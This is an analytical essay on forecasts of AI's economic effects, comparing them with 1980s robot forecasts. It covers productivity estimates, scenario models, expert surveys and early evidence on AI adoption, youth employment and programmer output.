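Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is an exposure study that does include prices, and it addresses almost the same question as the Carnegie-Mellon survey. Anthropic found that robots can now do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, or 34 per cent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If that figure is also a share of working time, robots are cheaper for less than 1 per cent of the hours they could work.

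Much of the cost of automating a welder's job comes from the tasks around the weld. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that a robot with a camera can do the welding itself. But someone also has to move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as a human welder. Tanner and Adolfson reported a similar pattern in the 1980s, finding that the robot made up less than half the cost of an installation.

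If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects it to take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10 per cent of tasks. Choi puts that rate at about 3 per cent a year, which would make a robot 70 per cent cheaper over the 40 years. The forecast extends a past trend over four decades, and Tani's smooth curves for robot density failed within five years. In the 1980s, robots were more expensive to adopt than their makers had hoped, but this time adoption could turn out cheaper than forecast. If AI lets a factory set up a robot by describing the job to it, engineering costs could fall much faster than the price of the arm.

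### Acemoglu's chain

Daron Acemoglu, whose work with Restrepo measured the effect of robots on regions, made the best-known sceptical calculation about AI in 2024. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those that are profitable to automate × cost saving on each

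Acemoglu used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by value, were exposed to AI. He took the share of exposed work that companies could profitably automate, 23 per cent, from a study of computer vision. He then averaged the results of experiments with early AI tools in writing and customer service, which suggested a saving of 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.3 per cent.

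0.20 × 0.23 × 0.143 = 0.0066

The gain is therefore 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes a matching result in its review of the debate. Acemoglu considered even 0.66 per cent too high, because the experiments had used tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

The Carnegie-Mellon study estimated that the robots of 1981 could do one million jobs, but it left out profitability and cost savings. The share of those jobs that was profitable to automate turned out to be very small. At two jobs per robot, the robots in use in about 1990 had replaced 74,000 jobs, or 7 per cent of the million. If Ayres and Miller had used Acemoglu's 23 per cent for the profitable share, they would have forecast 230,000 jobs, which is three times too many but would still have been one of the better forecasts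 of the decade.

Acemoglu's estimate multiplies three numbers together, so their errors multiply too. If each number is half what it should be, the result is too low by a factor of eight. All three came from evidence about AI in 2023 or earlier, and the second was about computer vision rather than language models. A company that wants a camera to inspect its own products may have to pay for a system that nobody else can use, whereas millions of companies share the cost of a language model.

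### The chain with newer numbers

The cost saving has probably changed most. In an August 2026 survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's own staff. These are people's own estimates for tasks that suit AI, so a 75 per cent saving is not typical yet, but it is a reasonable figure for what better models might do over ten years.

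Exposure may have risen too. GPT-4 rated 13.5 per cent of tasks as directly exposed and another 41.4 per cent as exposed with extra software or the ability to interpret images. Some of that software now exists, since AI systems can use browsers and other programs to carry out work in several steps. Counting all of these tasks gives 55 per cent, which is more than Mouchel and colleagues' models support.

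The table changes Acemoglu's assumptions one at a time. The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| AI saves 75% of the labour | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| More tasks exposed as well | 55% | 23% | 40% | 5% | 0.5 points |
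| Half of them profitable as well | 55% | 50% | 40% | 11% | 1 point |

The same three links can give an answer almost seventeen times as large, so the dispute is less about economic theory than it looks. The last two rows are close to other economists' estimates. Karger and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, which also starts from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and Filippucci and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 to 0.6.

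The second link is the hardest to update because it depends on how fast companies change. Forked Lightning cites research by Comin and Hobijn, which found that countries adopted new technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention, though the delay has shortened. American factories didn't get half of their mechanical power from electricity until about 40 years after Edison's light bulb, partly because they had to rebuild to use it. A law firm can start using a language model immediately, but it may take much longer to decide who checks the results and what to do with its trainees.

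The formula also works best when the changes are small. If AI made legal drafting almost free, clients would spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on work that AI had not made cheaper, such as nursing or building. Further improvements in drafting would then matter less to the economy, and the last row would be too high. The chain also leaves out any effect of AI on research. If AI speeds up the invention of new products, or of better AI, the gain could be far larger than any figure in the table.

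### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, built at Anthropic. In this model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The paper gives results for three paths of AI capability up to 2030.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports a modest scenario in which people use AI for just 4 per cent of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The share of tasks is close to Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent (23 per cent of 20 per cent), but the economic gain is more than twice as large and comes sooner, partly because GDP also rises when companies invest more.

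Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* includes a substantial scenario in which AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. In that scenario, Anthropic's paper still puts unemployment within its historical range. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 15 per cent a year, the number of cognitive jobs falls by more than a fifth from its mid-2026 level, and unemployment reaches almost 12 per cent.

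Unlike Leontief and Duchin, Korinek and colleagues let output grow as AI becomes more productive. They also include the time displaced workers spend looking for work, so their model can produce unemployment, which Leontief and Duchin's could not do properly.

As with Leontief and Duchin, the most important numbers come from outside the model. Korinek and colleagues have to assume how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it, and they give no probabilities for the three paths. A newspaper could easily report 12 per cent unemployment as a forecast, much as readers once did with Leontief and Duchin's 20 million jobs. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, which affected unemployment far more than robots did after 1980.

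### What expert panels expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities that a model can't supply. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Everyone made forecasts for the economy as a whole, then made them again assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. The survey counted AI as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

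The Michigan Delphi panel of the early 1980s gave a single forecast for the robot market, so nobody could tell whether its members disagreed about the robots themselves or about the customers who would buy them. Karger and colleagues could separate the two, and found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive.

Even if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expected GDP to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and AI would cause about half of the fall, or around ten million jobs. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth more than four times as fast, twenty years earlier, so if such machines are built, one of the two projections will be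 badly wrong about their effects.

The sample may not represent experts in general. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on it may think differently from those who declined.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a separate panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. Panellists estimated when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

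Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050, which implies overall chances of about 20 and 40 per cent. Reporting only "2050" would make the panel sound much more certain than it was. The question was about ability, so employers could still have reasons to keep their staff when the date came.

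The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it may expect too little progress from AI. The institute asked it to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The best model managed about an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for December. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had made most of a year's expected progress in under three weeks. One result can't show whether a forecast for 2050 is wrong. The panels and the industry in the 1980s, by contrast, had expected too much.

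### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Some individual forecasters expect much faster progress. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, wrote in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel then expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to reach an easier target about twenty years later than that.

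Patel's argument starts from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in the autumn of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI is best at problems where a computer can check the answer. Patel thinks most AI research is like this, because a laboratory can test whether a new method trains a better model without understanding why it works. Once AI does the research, each improvement would help produce the next. METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic, found that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

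The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities. That is a good answer for AI research, if Patel is right about what such research involves. It is less convincing for "every field", since nobody can quickly check whether a company chose the right strategy or a teacher handled a difficult class well.

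A few months earlier, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel explained the change at length, whereas Ayres and Miller once moved a forecast by fifteen years without giving a reason. Still, Patel's forecast could change again, given how much it changed in three months.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, because the models still lack basic abilities to learn. Many forecasts of the early 1980s ignored this distinction between performing a task, such as welding, and replacing the worker who does it.

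Others who follow AI closely are less confident about the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade after Patel's date for superintelligence and a decade before the panel's median. Both also made predictions that people can check much sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

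## Early evidence on AI in firms and the labour market

It is too early to check forecasts for 2030, but some early effects of AI are measurable four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI has spread among American businesses faster than robots did, and programmers who use it write far more code. AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Employers have hired fewer young people for jobs such as programming and customer service, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

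### A quarter of American businesses

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the figure to 17.3 per cent in November 2025. It reached 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

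The Bureau changed the question again that month, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. The change seems to have made little difference, since the next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

Other ways of counting produce much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared those answers with a survey of individuals, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives.

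| Who the figure counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| American businesses, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Americans using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% |

Much of the disagreement comes from firm size. In the unweighted Census figure, a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. By October 2026, about 41 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23 per cent of those with fewer than five. Employees also use chatbots without telling the person who fills in the survey.

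These figures don't measure how much people use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but on average for only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

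The Census Bureau got similar answers when it asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and the rest no change, almost the same as two years earlier. These are presumably percentages of the businesses that used AI, since 5.4 per cent reported a change in the earlier round, when only about 5 per cent of all businesses used it. The survey counted businesses rather than jobs, so one large company's cuts could outweigh many small firms' hiring.

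Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25 per cent within six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 per cent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI six months later, and that 25 per cent were using it by November. Forecasts of robot purchases in the 1980s were nearly all too high, though most were for periods much longer than six months.

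### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then compared employment by age. They first released the study in August 2025 and have since updated it.

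Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

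The decline is too small to have much effect on national employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore come to less than 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms still grew by 6 per cent.

Employers reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them. After 2022, young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. German factories had reduced their workforces in the same way when they installed robots. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have risen among graduates in exposed jobs. They found little change in basic salaries, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in software.

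The decline was largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and the pattern did not appear in those where people mainly work on tasks with it. This is some of the best evidence that AI played a part in the decline, since a general slump in office work should not depend on how people use Claude.

#### Other explanations

Occupations more exposed to AI also have more office work, more remote work and more graduates, so anything else that changed for graduates in offices could look like an effect of AI. The effect of robots was similarly hard to isolate, because the towns with the most robots also made cars.

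Frank and colleagues have pointed out that employment was already falling for some young workers in exposed occupations before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. That reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so it can't explain the other 17 points.

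Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested that interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, caused the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed. But their measure of sensitivity came from earlier rate rises that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may not have captured what happened to software companies in 2022. The gap kept growing even after rates started to fall. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the pattern in online professional profiles and job advertisements, but it explained little of the pattern in the ADP data.

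Education makes the most difference. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The smaller estimate is better if students who missed school during the pandemic are less employable. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case subtracting the effect of education also subtracts part of the effect of AI.

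The gap is also much larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey, which is consistent with no gap. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did relatively well in the household survey. Some of the jobs that disappeared from ADP's clients may have moved to firms outside the sample, such as new companies.

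It is fairly clear that young people are finding it harder to get office jobs at large American companies. The evidence that AI is the main reason is stronger than in 2025, because the difficulty has continued after several other explanations stopped applying, but it is still circumstantial.

### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not see which employers used AI, because ADP had removed the firms' names. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had this information for Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers.

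Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

They also found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but that it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. In the ADP data, much of the decline had happened by the end of 2024.

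A comparison of employers can still miss some effects. A company that has not yet adopted AI may stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work. An advertising agency that uses AI may also take clients from one that doesn't, causing the second agency to hire fewer people. The Danish records end before companies had much chance to use AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without supervision. The 2026 paper is a retitled revision of a 2025 paper and adds no later employment data.

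Pay and hours did not change, but people's tasks did. In workplaces with an active policy on AI, about 17 per cent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

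### More code, but not as much more software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so studies of their work provide the clearest evidence of its effects within companies. Three company experiments gave an early coding assistant to a randomly chosen group from a total of 4,867 developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that developers given the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The assistant only suggested the next few lines of code, while later tools write entire programs.

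In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the results by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate is an increase of 46 per cent. Stricter methods give highly uncertain estimates of 14 to 18 per cent, which probably understate the effect because it grows with practice. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

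The company had more trouble checking the code than writing it. The number of pull requests for each reviewer doubled. The share that employees reviewed fell from 89 per cent before the change to 68 per cent afterwards, and they more often approved pull requests without comment. AI reviewed 84 per cent. The company did not undo a larger share of its code changes, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply, but some software faults take years to appear.

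The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number per developer doubled, so the number of people submitting them must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had rarely written code before. Even so, nothing suggests that the company needed fewer programmers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

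| Activity | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for customers. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model with equal weights shows what this implies:

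output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the code AI helps to write and *H* is the human work that follows, and both start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by at most 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were appearing in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI has been most useful.

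### What slowed robots down and what slows AI down

The number of robots in American factories grew by about 24 per cent a year from 1982 to 1990. The share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services grew by more than 60 per cent a year between September 2023 and late 2025. This comparison favours AI, because a business counts as a user even if only one employee has used a chatbot. But most of the obstacles that discouraged companies from buying robots are much weaker for software that more than a billion people already use.

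Cost is the clearest example. A typical robot installation cost about $125,000, and the factory wanted to recover that within two or three years. The company that He and colleagues studied put no limit on its developers' use of AI, and by April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on the main tool, or about $10,300 a year. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, the tool has to save only about 5 per cent of their time to cover its cost. A company can also cancel the next month if it is disappointed, so it has little need for a payback rule.

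Spending on AI can grow quickly, though. Nine months earlier, the company had been spending $42 a month per developer. A robot costs little more to run when it is used more, but AI companies charge for each use, so price could start to discourage businesses as their use of AI grows.

Simple uses of AI need almost none of the custom installation that factory robots required. Workers can also start using AI on their own, which was not possible with welding robots. In Danish workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one for work. Small firms, which had little reason to buy robots, now use AI at more than half the rate of the largest firms.

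Connecting AI to a company's older systems is still difficult, just as fitting robots into old plants was for engineers in the 1980s. At the software company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was only 12 per cent, and the true effect could have been zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

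Companies no longer need a rare specialist to start using AI, but skill still matters. Heavy users at the software company roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The difference may be partly because the most productive developers chose to use AI more. In Denmark, 28 per cent of workers used chatbots daily where employers encouraged them and provided both tools and training, compared with 7 per cent where employers did none of these.

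Reorganisation remains the biggest obstacle. A company that produces twice as much code needs to change how it reviews code, plans products and trains beginners, and buying an AI subscription doesn't make those changes. General Motors had similar trouble after it bought its robots. Factories may also change slowly because much of their work is physical. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* presents national figures that place manufacturing in the lower half of industries for AI use.

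### Will organisations keep setting the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work out how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

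Many leaders of AI companies expect much faster change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026. The forecast period runs to 2030, but so far employment has fallen by about 11 per cent even among the most exposed young workers.

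The best argument for expecting a break with the past is that AI may soon do the research that improves AI, as Patel and others predict. In the model above, human work limits output only because AI can't do it. If better AI could review the code, choose the product and deal with the customers, *H* would grow along with *A* and the limit would disappear. Companies that refused to change could then lose business to new ones that had never needed the old departments. The robots of the 1980s couldn't help design better robots, so their slow spread is poor evidence against this argument.

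Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but doubt it is close. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Writing a paper tests research ability better than a set of short problems does, but AI is improving so fast that the result may not hold for long.

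The evidence from companies is mixed. Releases had risen more than a quarter as much as commits after the first generation of coding tools, but only a sixth as much after three generations, so newer AI has not yet removed the human bottleneck. He and colleagues also found no clear extra gain for AI users when more capable models came out, though the comparison was weak because so few developers were still working without AI. But the company they studied handed most of its code review to machines within months of setting its target, whereas car makers never found such an easy way around the limits of their robots.

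For the next few years, how quickly AI changes most industries will probably still depend on how quickly organisations can adapt. This is much less certain in software, where companies can change their methods quickly, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI could do nearly all of the remaining human work.

### What to measure now

Nobody in 1982 counted the jobs that each robot replaced, but assessors of AI can start such a count now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* already publishes regular employment figures by occupation and experience, but only for firms that use the payroll provider ADP.

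Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. American states already collect quarterly earnings for nearly all employees, but most don't ask for occupations. Reporting occupations would be tedious for employers, but would show whether jobs missing from one group of firms had appeared in another. The records should include bonuses and count hires and departures separately. Assessors also need to follow school-leavers and graduates from when they start looking for work.

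Those records would be much more useful if researchers could link them to each employer's use of AI, as they did in Denmark. Employers should report how much they spend on AI, which tasks they have given it and how much time people spend checking the results, not just whether they use it. Much of this information is in the billing records of a few AI companies, which could share it with statistical agencies without revealing what anyone typed.

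Official surveys also need to keep asking the same question. The Census Bureau has changed its wording twice in a year, and after the first change it could no longer compare its figures with earlier ones. Whenever it changes the wording, it could still give the old version to a few thousand businesses so that researchers can measure the effect. It should also keep asking businesses what they expect, and extend the forecast period from six months to several years.

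The best data on cause and effect would come from companies that introduce AI in stages. A bank with 200 branches can't train all of them in the same week, so it could draw lots to decide which go first. It could then compare hiring, pay, mistakes and finished work at the early branches with those at the branches still waiting. This would cost very little, but the bank has to do it before every branch has the software.
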